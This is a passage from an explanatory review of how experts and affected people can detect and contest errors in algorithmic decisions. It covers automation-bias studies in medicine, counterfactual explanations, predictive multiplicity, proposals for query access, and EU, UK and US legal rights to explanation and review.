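This result supports only limited conclusions, because the test had just eight clinicians and ten cases, and its measure of benefit combined accuracy with confidence. Someone who became less confident after reading a nonsensical explanation would score lower on such a measure, even though the reaction was sensible. The test does show that the explanation affected what clinicians did or how sure they felt, even when the recommended dose stayed the same.

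A language model's written reasons may be more useful to a doctor than a coloured map. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (2026) randomly assigned 101 physicians to four groups to diagnose radiology cases. One group worked alone, and the other three received a language model's plain answer, a comparison of several possible diagnoses, or an answer with step-by-step reasoning. The group that saw step-by-step reasoning was the most accurate.

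A doctor can use a model's written reasoning even though it may not match how the model reached its answer. If the reasoning refers to fluid around the lung, the doctor can look for it on the scan. The explanation then works as a list of things to check, much like the circles on the lung scans at Urbanside.

However, doctors can become more accurate on average without getting better at rejecting wrong answers. A fluent argument for a wrong diagnosis may be more persuasive than the diagnosis alone. Sánchez reports a trial in which erroneous advice from a language model misled physicians trained in AI literacy. Liu, Han and colleagues (2026) similarly say in *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, that explanations do not consistently reduce automation bias and can occasionally increase trust in incorrect recommendations.

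### Good advice that experts did not use

An expert who distrusts every untraceable recommendation avoids automation bias but also misses corrections to their own mistakes. Roser, Meinikheim and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence‐assisted Endoscopy and Examiner Confidence*, measured these missed corrections in the diagnosis of Barrett's oesophagus, a change in the lining of the gullet that can develop into cancer. Twenty-two endoscopists, four of them experts in the condition, watched videos of examinations and judged whether there was early cancer or a precursor. They then judged the videos again with an AI system that highlighted suspicious areas.

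The study reports 1,034 decisions made with the AI. In 165 of them (16%), the endoscopist gave a wrong answer although the AI was right. In 154 of these, the endoscopist had started with the wrong answer and kept it. In the other 11, the endoscopist switched from a right answer to a wrong one against the AI's advice.

The counts also show how much accuracy was lost between the software and the final diagnosis.

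| Who decides | Correct decisions out of 1,034 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Endoscopists before seeing the AI's advice | 710 | 69% |
| Endoscopists with the AI's advice | 770 | 74% |
| The AI alone | 880 | 85% |
| Someone who always picks the correct side when the two disagree | 950 | 92% |

The endoscopists gained about six percentage points from the advice, but would have gained about sixteen by following it blindly. Roser and colleagues mention that "blind trust" might improve results in some tasks, which is uncomfortable for anyone who regards human review as a safeguard. But the last row of the table shows 70 cases in which the endoscopist was right at first and the AI was wrong, and blind trust would have replaced those correct judgments with wrong ones.

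The endoscopists evidently found it hard to tell good advice from bad, since they were only slightly more likely to switch to the AI's answer when it was right than when it was wrong. They switched from a wrong answer to the AI's right one in 86 of 240 cases (36%), and from a right answer to the AI's wrong one in 20 of 70 cases (29%).

The steadiness of the AI's on-screen highlight could have been a useful clue. The highlight sometimes stayed in place for more than three seconds and sometimes flickered on and off. A steady highlight accompanied 82.2% of the successful corrections but only 37.5% of the harmful ones. In later interviews, endoscopists who had disregarded the AI often could not say exactly why, except that its advice "did not feel right".

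The experts made less use of correct advice than the non-experts. When their first answer was wrong and the AI was right, the experts switched in 16 of 57 cases (28%), compared with 70 of 183 (38%) for the non-experts. With only four experts, this is weak evidence of a general difference, but it fits the pathology study, where people with more experience relied less on the model. Relying less on a model protects experienced doctors from bad advice but can also make them miss good advice.

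Doctors may also be leaving useful information from language models unused. In a randomised trial that Sánchez reviews, physicians with access to GPT-4 scored 76% on diagnostic reasoning and those without it scored 74%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. GPT-4 alone scored 92%. The trial used written cases, and newer models have since surpassed GPT-4. It is also unclear how many physicians rejected a good answer and how many never asked a question that would have produced one.

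### Why disagreements are hard to settle

Lebovitz and colleagues observed that radiologists regularly settled disagreements by asking each other what they had seen. If two of them disagreed about a shadow on a scan, one might learn that the other had noticed an older image or mistaken a rib for a nodule. When radiologists disagreed with an opaque tool, they could compare its conclusion with their own but could not compare the reasons.

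The expert then has to fall back on general impressions of who is more reliable. In the Barrett's study, the AI was right in 240 of the 310 cases where it and the endoscopist initially disagreed. If the endoscopists had known this, they would have had good reason to usually follow the AI, but they still couldn't have recognised the 70 cases where it was wrong unless something in the video showed the error.

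An expert can get around this by checking the conclusion directly, as the lung radiologists did. How well this works depends on the decision. A second look at an X-ray may show in seconds whether it supports a suspected fracture, but a loan officer cannot check today whether a borrower will default in two years. According to research that Liu and colleagues cite, people defer more to automated advice as it becomes harder to verify.

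Checking also takes time, and the tools at Urbanside gave radiologists more to check. Radiologists asked colleagues for a second opinion only when they were in real doubt, but the tools gave one on every patient, including the simple cases, and radiologists had to investigate or ignore each disagreement. Hospitals often buy such software to save time. If managers then shorten the time allowed for each case, as Lebovitz and colleagues fear, doctors will have less chance to find the software's mistakes.

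Finally, disagreeing with a recommendation may require more work than agreeing with it. The Allegheny screeners needed a supervisor's signature to override a high score but not to follow one. An override also leaves a record that can look bad if the child later comes to harm, because it shows that the screener dismissed the software's warning.

Experts can also face pressure not to defer to the software. Radiologists at Urbanside remained responsible for their diagnoses whatever the tool showed. One breast radiologist explained that if a doctor found an area worrying, the tool's failure to mark it could not justify skipping a biopsy. A doctor who skipped it would need to defend agreeing with the tool.

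Lebovitz and colleagues suggest that requiring experts to explain their overrides might encourage them to investigate the tool's results more thoroughly. Busy experts could equally learn that agreeing with the tool is the quickest way to finish a case. None of these studies compared the same experts with and without such a requirement, so its effect is unknown.

### From the experiment to the ward

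People in an experiment know that their mistakes won't harm a patient, which may make them less careful than they are at work. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (Ziadeh and Knoche, 2025) supports this suspicion. It sorts studies by whether they found automation bias. Many of the studies that found it used crowd workers, who are paid by the task, or gave professionals work unrelated to their jobs. When experts did a realistic version of their own work, the evidence of bias was much weaker, and four such studies found little or none.

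Ziadeh and Knoche suggest that participants in the other studies had little incentive to review the advice properly. This is plausible, but their sample is small and their counts of the studies that found bias are slightly inconsistent. Most of those studies also asked for predictions about the future, which are harder to check than diagnoses, so motivation may not be the whole explanation. It also does not explain the mammography experiment, in which radiologists read mammograms and still followed a lot of bad advice.

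An experiment that plants many errors can make a tool look more harmful than it would be in practice. In the mammography experiment, 30% of the suggestions were wrong, and at that rate the inexperienced radiologists would be right about 62% of the time overall. If only 5% of the suggestions were wrong and the radiologists reacted in the same way, they would be right about 77% of the time.

But radiologists might react differently to a tool that is nearly always right. They may stop checking after a month without a bad suggestion, whereas several in one afternoon would give them reason to be suspicious. Automation bias could then make them more likely to accept any given error, even though errors would be rarer. Invented advice is also a problem because researchers may choose mistakes that are more obvious, or more tempting, than a real model's.

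Experiments often show doctors far more disease than they normally see. Al-Bazzaz, Janicijevic and Strand (2024), in *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence*, used a set of mammograms with one cancer for every healthy case. In the Swedish MASAI screening trial, which Sánchez reviews, standard reading found about 5 cancers per 1,000 women.

How much weight a doctor should give a mark on the screen depends on how common cancer is among the women being tested. A tool might mark 90% of women with cancer and 10% of women without it. If half the women in a set have cancer, 90% of those marked have the disease. In a screening programme with 5 cancers per 1,000 women, the tool marks four or five women with cancer and about 100 without, so only about 4% of marked women have it. A radiologist who gives every mark great weight would do well in the experiment but would alarm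 many healthy women in the clinic. The breast radiologists at Urbanside, who dismissed most of the marks they saw, may have adapted reasonably to their patients.

Trials in working clinics avoid these distortions, and some have had good results. MASAI assigned more than 100,000 women to standard reading by two radiologists or to reading with AI support. Radiologists with AI support detected 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 under standard reading, and their reading workload was 44% lower. Such a trial measures how well doctors and software perform together over thousands of patients. It was not designed to show what a radiologist does when the software is wrong, which is what matters to the patient in that case.

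Regular use of AI may also weaken experts' own skills. In a colonoscopy study that Sánchez reviews, doctors found precancerous growths in 28.4% of examinations done without AI before their clinics introduced it, and in 22.4% of those done without AI after they had become used to working with it. This was a single before-and-after comparison, so other changes in the clinics or their patients could explain the drop. If routine use does weaken doctors' skills, they will also become worse at noticing when the tool is wrong, because their own reading of the case is often all they have to compare it with.

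## What would show that one particular output is wrong?

An expert who doubts a model's recommendation can often offer only a competing opinion. To get a decision reversed, a person needs evidence that the organisation behind it cannot reasonably ignore. Explanations of the model's output rarely provide such evidence because most serve a different purpose.

### Contesting, recourse and justification

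In *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, Huang and Grote (2026) distinguish three things that people may want to do with information about a model: justification, recourse and contesting.

Justifying a model means defending its use as a whole. A bank can justify its credit model by showing that it ranks thousands of borrowers accurately and does not rely on improper features. Experts do this work, and the developer and the bank bear the burden of proof. An applicant who seeks recourse treats the refusal as correct and focuses on her next application. To contest the refusal, she has to find the error in the decision already made, and she may have to do so against the bank's wishes. If the model is right about 95% of applicants, she can accept that figure and still argue that she is one of the other 5%.

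Advice that is useful for recourse may be useless for contesting a decision. Huang and Grote imagine a job applicant, Kenji, whom an employer would have hired if he had been white or if he had had one more year of experience. He can gain experience, but only the fact about race gives him grounds to contest the decision. Recourse generally depends on features a person can change, while discrimination complaints usually involve features they can't.

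Huang and Grote also distinguish evidence strong enough to trigger a review from evidence strong enough to overturn the decision. They call a decision contestable once the person meets the lower standard by showing a serious possibility of error.

### What counts as a wrong decision

If a bank refuses an applicant who would have repaid the loan, the decision is wrong in one sense, even if the bank did everything properly. Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026), in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, therefore use two standards of correctness, both of which judge decisions by the bank's own aims. For the loan network, with its threshold of 0.5, they apply as follows.

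| Decision | The lender refuses if |
|---|---|
| Normatively correct | the applicant would in fact default |
| Epistemically correct | more than half of all people with her true features default |
| Actual | the model's estimate for her recorded features is above 0.5 |

Suppose 80% of people who have missed a payment and recently moved will default. Refusing all of them a loan is epistemically correct, because it follows the true rate and the lender's threshold, but it is normatively wrong for the one in five who would have repaid. None of these people can prove they belong to that fifth, so their evidence will usually concern the estimate, the record or facts the model left out.

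Someone might also argue that the threshold is too strict or that counting house moves is unfair. Freiesleben and colleagues accept such arguments but set them aside, because these are objections to the bank's standards rather than to how well it meets them.

### Why a strange explanation is not enough

Many scholars have hoped that people could spot a model's mistakes by comparing explanations of its outputs with common sense. Freiesleben and colleagues tested this idea on the German Credit dataset. They trained a decision tree that refused an applicant who had asked for 1,344 but would have accepted the same applicant for 1,382. In a LIME explanation, a larger request also counted in the applicant's favor, whereas most people would expect it to count against them.

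The conflict between the two decisions is good evidence that something is wrong with the tree, but it doesn't show that the refusal was wrong. If two almost identical applications deserve the same decision, one of the tree's decisions is wrong, and it may be the approval at 1,382.

A calculation adapted from one of their counterexamples shows how this can happen. Suppose a lender approves anyone whose estimated chance of repaying is above 0.5, but its model doubles every true chance below 0.5. An applicant with a true chance of 0.2 gets an estimate of 0.4, so the lender refuses her. A very similar applicant with a true chance of 0.26 gets an estimate of 0.52, so the lender approves him. The first applicant can truthfully complain that someone very similar got the loan, but the lender should have refused both.

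An explanation showing that a factor moves the estimate in the wrong direction can be even weaker evidence that a particular output is wrong. A model might wrongly lower its estimate as income rises and still put everyone with a similar income on the correct side of the threshold. Common sense can also be mistaken. A lender may have good reason to treat a 17-year-old and an 18-year-old differently, and very high incomes sometimes come from irregular work.

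Freiesleben and colleagues conclude that such a clash proves at most that the model makes an error somewhere near the case. Most models make some errors, so this is a weak reason to reverse one decision, though it can be a better reason to stop using the model. Their decision tree classified about 68% of the applicants in the test data correctly, while approving everyone would have been correct for about 70%.

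### A false entry in the record

Evidence of a false entry is much stronger. Suppose the applicant whom the loan network refused at a risk of 0.8 proves that the missed payment in her file belongs to someone else with the same name. Only the house move is left, so the corrected input is (0, 1) and the calculation becomes

risk = 0.2 + 0.6 × max(0, 0 + 1 − 1) = 0.2

The lender should have approved the applicant. Freiesleben and colleagues prove more generally that if a model makes correct decisions when it has the true features, and the true features lead to a different decision, then the original decision was epistemically wrong. Assuming that the model is correct helps the applicant, even though it may sound too generous to the lender, because the lender could reject that assumption only by disputing its own model.

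To make this argument, she needs to see the recorded features, prove the correct values and have someone run the corrected file through the same model. The last step matters because many errors do not change the output. An error in her recorded income, for example, would not help her, since the loan network does not use income.

Explanations don't reliably reveal false entries, because the lender may send a counterfactual about something else in the file. Huang and Grote recommend showing applicants their records and asking them to confirm the entries.

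### A fact the model never received

Sometimes every entry is true but the model lacks a fact that would change the decision. Suppose the applicant did miss the payment, but only because she was in hospital, and the loan network has no input for the reason. If 80% of people with both marks default, but only 30% of those who missed the payment because of a hospital stay, the refusal is correct given the two recorded features but wrong once the lender knows why she missed the payment.

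Freiesleben and colleagues call such a fact overruling evidence. They appeal to an old philosophical principle that beliefs should rest on all the available evidence, and they offer a theorem in support. If two models each give the true probabilities for the features they use, the one with more features will, on average, make no more normatively wrong decisions than the other.

As stated, the theorem holds only for a threshold of 0.5, which is the loan network's threshold. Suppose a lender refuses anyone with a risk above 0.3 and approves a group whose risk is 0.25. The lender is wrong about the 25% who default. A new fact then divides the group into two halves, with risks of 0.1 and 0.4, and the lender refuses the riskier half. The lender is now wrong about the 10% of the safer half who default and the 60% of the riskier half who would have repaid, which is 35% of the whole group.

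The extra fact still benefits this lender. A threshold of 0.3 makes sense if the costs of a default and of turning away a good customer are in the ratio 7 to 3. If those costs are 0.7 and 0.3, the extra fact reduces the average loss per applicant from 0.175 to 0.125. So the argument for considering new evidence still holds, provided that the lender counts the cost of its mistakes and not just their number.

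In practice, nobody has the second model. The lender probably has no default rate for people who missed a payment while in hospital, so the applicant has to argue how much lower her risk is. Freiesleben and colleagues expect this to end in negotiation. They say lenders should be most willing to listen when the model predicts poorly or its prediction for that person is uncertain.

A person may need specialist knowledge to see that a fact matters. Huang and Grote describe Yaojun, a vegan whom a hospital's model rates as likely to develop chronic fatigue. The link between veganism and fatigue is reasonable, since vegan diets tend to contain less iron. But Yaojun has thalassemia, a blood disorder that tends to leave patients with too much iron. To use this fact to challenge the rating, he must connect diet, iron, fatigue and his own diagnosis, which is a lot to expect of a patient who has received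 only a one-sentence explanation about being vegan.

### Equally good models that disagree

An applicant may also be able to show that the lender could just as well have chosen a model that approved her. In 2001, the statistician Leo Breiman pointed out that different models can fit the same data about equally well. He called this the Rashomon effect, after a film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same events. He was concerned that each model might explain the data differently. *Predictive Multiplicity in Classification* (Marx, du Pin Calmon and Ustun, 2019) examines what happens when the models also give conflicting predictions about people.

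Their simplest example has 100 people in four groups of 25, described by two yes-or-no features. Each model adds up the weighted features and compares the total with a threshold, as a traditional scorecard does.

| Features (x₁, x₂) | True outcome | Model A | Model B | Model C | Model D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | no | no | no | no | yes |
| (0, 1) | yes | yes | yes | no | yes |
| (1, 0) | yes | yes | no | yes | yes |
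| (1, 1) | no | yes | no | no | no |

Each of the four models is right about 75 of the 100 people, and no weighted sum can do better. But each is wrong about a different 25, so the choice of model affects the prediction for all 100 people. Accuracy gives no basis for choosing between the models because it is the same for all four.

Marx and colleagues measured the problem in eight American datasets about defendants and prisoners, in which the models mostly predicted new arrests. They considered every weighted-sum model whose error rate was within one percentage point of the best. Two measures describe how much these models disagree:

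- Ambiguity is the share of people for whom at least one of these models contradicts the best one.
- Discrepancy is the largest share of predictions that would change if a single one of these models replaced the best one.

Ambiguity ranged from 4% to 53%. In one dataset of defendants rated by the COMPAS tool, ambiguity was 44% and discrepancy was 17%. Ambiguity can also affect some groups more than others. In a related dataset about violent crime, it was 72.9% for African-Americans and 37.2% for white people.

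These figures are easy to overstate. An ambiguity of 44% means that, for 44% of people, the researchers found at least one model that gave a different prediction. It does not measure the share of models that disagreed about each person. The researchers' software searched for such a model for each person separately, and a less thorough search can miss most of the disagreement. When they trained 1,100 models with an ordinary method, they found an ambiguity of only 10% in the same COMPAS data.

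Two models can also make the same decision in every case and still give different risk estimates. *Predictive Multiplicity in Probabilistic Classification* (2022) gives an example in which two competing models estimate the risk for the same case at 9.3% and 40.0%. A lender that sets interest rates by risk would charge such a borrower very different rates depending on which model it used.

### What 30 dissenting models prove

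The network that uses only whether an applicant came through the broker fits the lender's old records as well as the loan network does. If the refused applicant has both marks but applied directly, the broker-only network gives her a risk of 0.2 and approves her. The old records cannot show which network is right about her, because everyone in them with both marks came through the broker.

Suppose the lender repeats its training process 100 times, varying only choices that it has no strong reason to make one way or the other, such as the random starting weights. Of the 100 equally good models, 70 refuse her and 30 approve her. Freiesleben and colleagues derive a lower bound on the chance of error from this split:

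- If refusal is the epistemically correct decision, the 30 approving models are wrong.
- If approval is correct, the 70 refusing models are wrong.

Either way, a model drawn at random from the 100 has at least a 30% chance of being wrong about her, because 30% is the smaller of the two shares. This assumes that her recorded features are accurate.

This probability applies before anyone knows which model the lender will draw, so it doesn't mean that her refusal has a 30% chance of being wrong. If refusal is correct, the model that refused her was right, and the models in error are the 30 that would have approved her, which the lender didn't use. Estimating the chance that her refusal was wrong would require further evidence about how often the majority is right in cases like hers.

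The bound also doesn't show which decision most of the models would make. If 97 of 100 models would approve her and the lender happened to use one of the other three, the bound is only 0.03, although her complaint looks much stronger than in a 70–30 split. An applicant should therefore ask for the number of models on each side as well as the bound.

A split of 70 to 30 seems enough to trigger a review, since it shows that the result depended heavily on arbitrary choices. It seems too weak to overturn the refusal automatically, because most of the equally good models support the refusal. Freiesleben and colleagues are more optimistic and count such a conflict as evidence that can justify a reversal. Marx and colleagues suggest that, depending on the case, an organisation might give people with conflicting predictions the favourable result, choose its model more carefully or decide not to use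 a model.

The dispute is partly about fairness rather than accuracy. *Resolving Predictive Multiplicity for the Rashomon Set* (2026) cites Black, Raghavan and Barocas, who wrote in 2022 of a "crisis of justifiability". If an equally accurate model would have approved an applicant, the lender has difficulty explaining why she in particular should be refused.

The count is meaningful only if the lender builds the models without the applicant in mind. The best model in Marx and colleagues' study predicted that one defendant would reoffend, but by searching they found another model with the same error rate that predicted the opposite. An applicant's expert could often find such a model, and a lender could fill its set with models that agree with its decision. Freiesleben and colleagues therefore want the models drawn at random, without regard to the person's features.

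Producing the models may take less work than lenders fear. Listing every competitive model is generally intractable, as *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment* (2026) notes, but a rough count may not require a full list. *Using predictive multiplicity to measure individual performance within the AI Act* (2026) reports that small sets of models came close to the result from a set of roughly two million. Variety among the models mattered, and it came from changing both the training data and the settings.

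Two models can give the same output for different reasons, which *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning* (2026) calls decision-basis multiplicity. If the applicant had both marks and also came through the broker, both networks would refuse her. If she then proved that the entry saying she had moved house was false, the original network would approve her, but the rival would still refuse her. The paper detects such differences by comparing feature attributions, but warns that different attributions do not prove that the models work differently.

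### When the reason itself is forbidden

A counterfactual can be strong evidence that a model used something it should not have. Huang and Grote discuss Kyle Behm, a man with bipolar disorder whom employers rejected for low-skilled service jobs after personality tests. If a better test result would have got him an interview, the test made the difference. He would still have to show that his condition lowered the result and had too little to do with the work, and his earlier job reports could help. A counterfactual that changes only a person's race might be enough on its own.

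This is consistent with the example of the 1,382 loan, where the applicant argued that the model's risk estimate was wrong and the counterfactual could not show which of two decisions was mistaken. A person who complains of discrimination argues instead that race should not have affected the decision at all. The counterfactual shows that it did, whatever the correct risk estimate is.

Finding the right counterfactual is difficult. A model might reject a non-white woman whom it would have accepted as a white man, but not as a white woman or a man of her own race. Testing race and sex separately would miss this. With ten such yes-or-no features, there are 1,023 possible combinations of changes to check, and an employer that chooses which counterfactual to send the applicant has little reason to choose a damaging one.

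### Letting people run the model

Query access lets the person making the complaint run the model on changed inputs of their choice and see the result. Freiesleben and colleagues want people to have it for a limited set of inputs, mainly to check whether correcting an entry would change the decision.

Huang and Grote propose letting the person affected by a decision make repeated queries of their own choice. Behm could test the personality result, then his race, then both, without waiting for the employer to raise either subject. Because many people would not know what to ask, Huang and Grote would also provide case workers who have legal, statistical and professional knowledge. A case worker who knew Behm's medical history might suggest testing the personality result.

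*Beyond Explanation* (Stewart, 2026) makes the most detailed proposal, a right of counterfactual interrogation, and supports it with a survey of legal cases. After an adverse decision, the person would have 30 days to request access and could run 50 queries on the version of the model that made the decision. Each query would return a score, a confidence interval and a percentile rank, but no weights or training data. If the organisation had not kept that version, a reviewer would presume in the person's favour.

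The person would test changes that ought not to matter, such as another way of writing a name or a date. Under Stewart's proposal, any of these results would be grounds for appeal:

- The change turns a rejection into an acceptance, or the reverse.
- It moves the person's rank by more than 15 percentile points.
- It moves the rank of someone close to the threshold by more than 5 percentile points.
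- At least three changes have effects that fit a known pattern of discrimination.

Stewart's invented example is Maria, a 58-year-old engineer with a score of 0.42 where the employer's threshold is 0.60.

| What Maria changes | New score |
|---|---|
| Graduation year, from 1991 to 2011 | 0.71 |
| Name, from Maria Gonzalez to Michael Gordon | 0.58 |
| "25 years enterprise" to "extensive full-stack" | 0.64 |
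| Older technologies to newer ones | 0.69 |

By Freiesleben and colleagues' reasoning, the wrong score could be the 0.71 for the younger version of Maria, so these results do not prove that 0.42 was wrong. They do show that the graduation year affected the result, which Maria would need to show in a complaint of age discrimination. The change of technologies is weaker evidence, because an employer may reasonably want someone who knows the newer ones. Stewart accepts that people will disagree about which changes ought to be harmless and leaves the decision to an independent reviewer. The employer would have to justify the differences, and Maria would win if it could not.

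The limits are provisional. Stewart says that harmless changes typically move a result by 2 to 5 percentile points, but that range comes from informal testing, and regulators would have to set the limits for each field.

### Objections to query access

Lenders may worry that applicants will learn to game the model. Someone who discovers that a certain job title raises the score could use it in the next application without being any more likely to repay. Huang and Grote add that people who are already well off could do this most easily. Stewart replies that 50 queries are too few to map a complex model, and that American civil rights groups have sent matched pairs of testers to landlords since 1968 without the feared abuse. But those testers were looking for discrimination and did not want to rent the flats, so the comparison is weak evidence about applicants who will apply again. For fraud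 detection, where gaming would defeat the purpose of the system, Stewart would let only licensed representatives run the tests.

Stewart also suggests limiting each person to 10 queries a month across all their applications. This would make gaming harder, but it is difficult to reconcile with the 50 queries allowed for each decision.

A competitor could also use the answers to copy the model. According to Stewart, 50 queries would explore less than 1% of the possibilities in a typical system with 10 to 50 features. That protects a large network reasonably well, but not a simple model. Four queries are enough to learn everything about the loan network. A plain logistic regression with 20 numerical features has 21 unknown numbers, so 21 well-chosen queries are enough to calculate all of them if the interface returns exact probabilities. The owner could round the scores, but that would hide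 small effects from honest users.

Queries can also expose other people's private information, because a model's answers sometimes allow inferences about its training records. Huang and Grote point to methods that reduce this risk, but these work only if the number of queries is limited, and fewer queries make the person less likely to find the error. Huang and Grote would balance privacy against the chance of finding the error according to how much is at stake.

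The organisation might also cheat by recognising test queries and answering them with a better-behaved model, much as Slack and colleagues designed classifiers to keep LIME from detecting their bias. Stewart proposes unannounced tests by regulators, compulsory logs and penalties like those for cheating on car emissions tests.

For many claimants, the greatest obstacle would be the work involved. Huang and Grote compare them to a patient with an unexplained headache who knows the details of her life but not which ones are relevant. Stewart proposes that the software automatically run a standard set of 10 to 15 tests and report the results in plain language, with publicly funded help for harder cases. At minimum, a claimant would then only have to request the tests and read the report. But Stewart concedes that most people may still need professional help, as in housing, where trained testers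 do the work.

Another objection is that these demands are a double standard, since nobody can rerun a human loan officer's decision with a different applicant. Stewart answers that a lawyer can question a loan officer under oath but not a model, so tests must replace questions. Freiesleben and colleagues address complaints about cost by suggesting that an organisation that cannot support challenges should perhaps not automate the decision. The number of challenges might be manageable. Stewart notes that about 200 million American consumers with credit records file roughly 8 million disputes a year, or 4 for every 100 people.

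### What an expert user could do with the same evidence

Doctors, loan officers and other expert users could use most of this evidence before a decision becomes final. They are well placed to notice false entries. A nurse who knows that a patient is on oxygen could correct a "room air" entry in the record and run the model again.

The expert using a model is often the first to see evidence that would justify overruling its output. Child-welfare screeners in Allegheny County, for example, had heard what the caller said, which the risk score left out. An expert with the final say can act on such evidence immediately, whereas the person the decision is about must persuade someone else. The consultants at Main Finance did not have the final say, so they could not have changed a decision even if they had learned that the customer had been in hospital.

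Rerunning a model with a changed input could help an expert find out whether its recommendation contains any new information. If a doctor could rerun the first version of Epic's sepsis model without the antibiotic order, and the alert disappeared, the alert would probably have reflected the doctor's own suspicion of sepsis. Busy wards may not have time for this, and it is harder with images, where the doctor would have to decide which pixels to alter.

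When equally good models disagree, an expert could take that as a reason to look more closely. A radiologist who learned that 30 of 100 models disagreed with the rest about a scan would have reason to examine it again, but not to prefer either answer. Freiesleben and colleagues propose giving the share of models that disagree to the people a decision is about, and did not test how professionals would react to it.

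A decision is harder for its subject to contest when a human has the final say. Huang and Grote leave such decisions aside because a person can misuse a good recommendation or correct a bad one, so an error in the model's output may not be an error in the decision. Stewart would still require an explanation if a harmless change moved an advisory score substantially. If the score influenced the human, the organisation must justify it, and if it did not, Stewart asks why the organisation uses the system at all. But a system can be worth using even if it doesn't influence every decision. A hospital might keep a tool that catches a few cancers a year even though it made no difference to most patients' diagnoses. To show that the score made no difference to a particular diagnosis, the hospital would need some record of what the doctor concluded before seeing it.

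## What do legal rights to explanation and human review provide?

Laws in the European Union, the United Kingdom and the United States give people some of the evidence they need to contest an automated decision. Depending on where they live and what the decision concerns, people can demand a copy of their data, reasons for the result or a review by a human. The table lists the main rights as they stood in December 2026. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) is the EU's main law on personal data, and the AI Act is its general law on artificial intelligence.

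| Right | Who holds it | What triggers it | What the holder gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 15 | Anyone whose personal data an organisation uses | A request | A copy of the data and, at least for solely automated decisions with serious effects, "meaningful information about the logic involved" |
| GDPR, Article 22 | The decision subject | A solely automated decision with legal or similarly significant effects | Human intervention, a chance to respond and a way to contest the decision |
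| EU Consumer Credit Directive, Article 18(8) | A consumer seeking credit | Automated processing in the credit assessment | An explanation and human review |
| AI Act, Article 86 | A person whom the decision seriously affects | A decision based on the output of a listed high-risk system | An explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision |
| UK GDPR, Articles 22A to 22D | The decision subject | A significant decision without meaningful human involvement | Information about the decision, a chance to respond, human intervention and a way to contest it |
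| US Equal Credit Opportunity Act | A credit applicant | A refusal or other adverse action | The specific principal reasons |
| Minnesota Consumer Data Privacy Act | A consumer | Profiling that contributes to a decision with significant effects | The reason, the data used and a new evaluation if the data were wrong |

None of these laws expressly gives people the right to query the model themselves, so someone who finds an error in her file usually depends on the organisation to run the corrected file through the model.

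### When a score counts as the decision

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal effects or affects them in a similarly significant way. An organisation may still automate such a decision if the decision is necessary for a contract, if a law authorises it or if the person explicitly consents. If the organisation relies on a contract or consent, it must at least let the person obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision.

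The word "solely" could make this right easy to avoid. If a credit agency calculates a score and a bank then refuses the loan, both can deny having made an automated decision, the agency because it only supplied a number and the bank because an employee signed the letter. The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) ruled on this arrangement in December 2023, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA. According to *how much information needs to be provided to data subjects*, by the law firm Arthur Cox, the score is itself the automated decision if a third party "draws strongly" on it to make, carry out or end a contract. The applicant can then demand an explanation from the agency, which knows how it calculated the score.

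However, "strongly" does not set a precise threshold. A bank that refuses everyone below 600 clearly draws strongly on the score, but it is less clear how a court would treat a bank whose staff read every file and approve a third of the low scorers. Article 22 would normally not cover a patient whose radiologist looks at a tool's marks and then makes their own diagnosis, even if the marks changed the radiologist's mind.

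### A phone contract for ten euros a month

The CJEU's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025) settled much of what an explanation must contain. A mobile phone operator had refused a 10-euro-a-month contract to a customer, called CK in the court papers, because the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet had rated her as not creditworthy in an automated assessment. When CK asked for the logic behind this, Dun & Bradstreet sent her a score that instead showed very good credit, and said it had given certain socio-demographic data about her "equal weighting".

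An Austrian court ruled in 2019 that the company had broken Article 15. The authority responsible for enforcing the ruling then decided that the company had done enough, although it had handed over nothing more. CK went back to court, and the judges in Vienna appointed an expert to say what she needed. The expert listed:

- the personal data behind each factor, such as her date of birth and address
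- the mathematical formula that produced the score
- the value she received for each factor
- the intervals within which different data get the same value

The expert also wanted the company to list the scores it had calculated under the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so that CK could check this information. A statistician could have recalculated her score from the first four items. The list of other scores could have shown whether the company used a different formula from the one it supplied.

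The Court of Justice set a different standard, holding that Article 15 gives people a "genuine right to an explanation" of the procedure and principles "actually applied" to their data. The explanation must be concise and intelligible, so neither a complex formula nor a description of every step is enough. A company cannot use the complexity of its system as an excuse. The Court suggested that the Austrian judges might accept a counterfactual explanation, which states how far a change in CK's data would have led to a different result.

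A one-sentence explanation might therefore be enough for the applicant whom the two-input loan network refused: "Without the missed payment, we would have approved you." If the false entry is the house move, that sentence will not reveal it. She can still find the error, because Article 15 entitles her to a copy of her data, and the Court confirmed that people must be able to check that their data are correct. The GDPR also gives her the right to have a false entry corrected, but it does not explicitly require the lender to rerun the model afterward and tell her the new result.

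A saliency map or feature attribution that misdescribes the model would fail the Court's "actually applied" standard, however clear it was. CK could suspect a problem because her good score contradicted the refusal, and the Court said the company had to explain such a contradiction, but most people who receive a false explanation have no contradiction to point to.

### What happens to trade secrets

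Dun & Bradstreet had argued that a trade secret excused it from telling CK more, and Austrian law generally denied access that would compromise such a secret. The Court ruled that EU law does not allow such a blanket exclusion. A company that claims secrecy must give the information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs both sides' interests and decides how much the person may see. The same procedure applies to other people's personal data, such as the scores on the expert's list.

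This improves outside scrutiny because a judge who has the formula can appoint someone to test it, even if the company persuades the judge to keep the formula from the customer. But the customer must first bring a complaint or a lawsuit, and CK had been in dispute for years over a contract worth 120 euros a year.

### Credit and high-risk AI

The Consumer Credit Directive, whose rules apply from 20 November 2026, has a lower threshold than Article 22. It covers any creditworthiness assessment that involves automated processing of personal data, even if an employee makes the final decision. According to *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence In Law* (Górski, 2026), consumers are entitled to a clear and comprehensible explanation of the assessment, including the logic and risks of the automated processing and its effects on the decision. They can also give their own view and ask for a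 review of the assessment and the decision.

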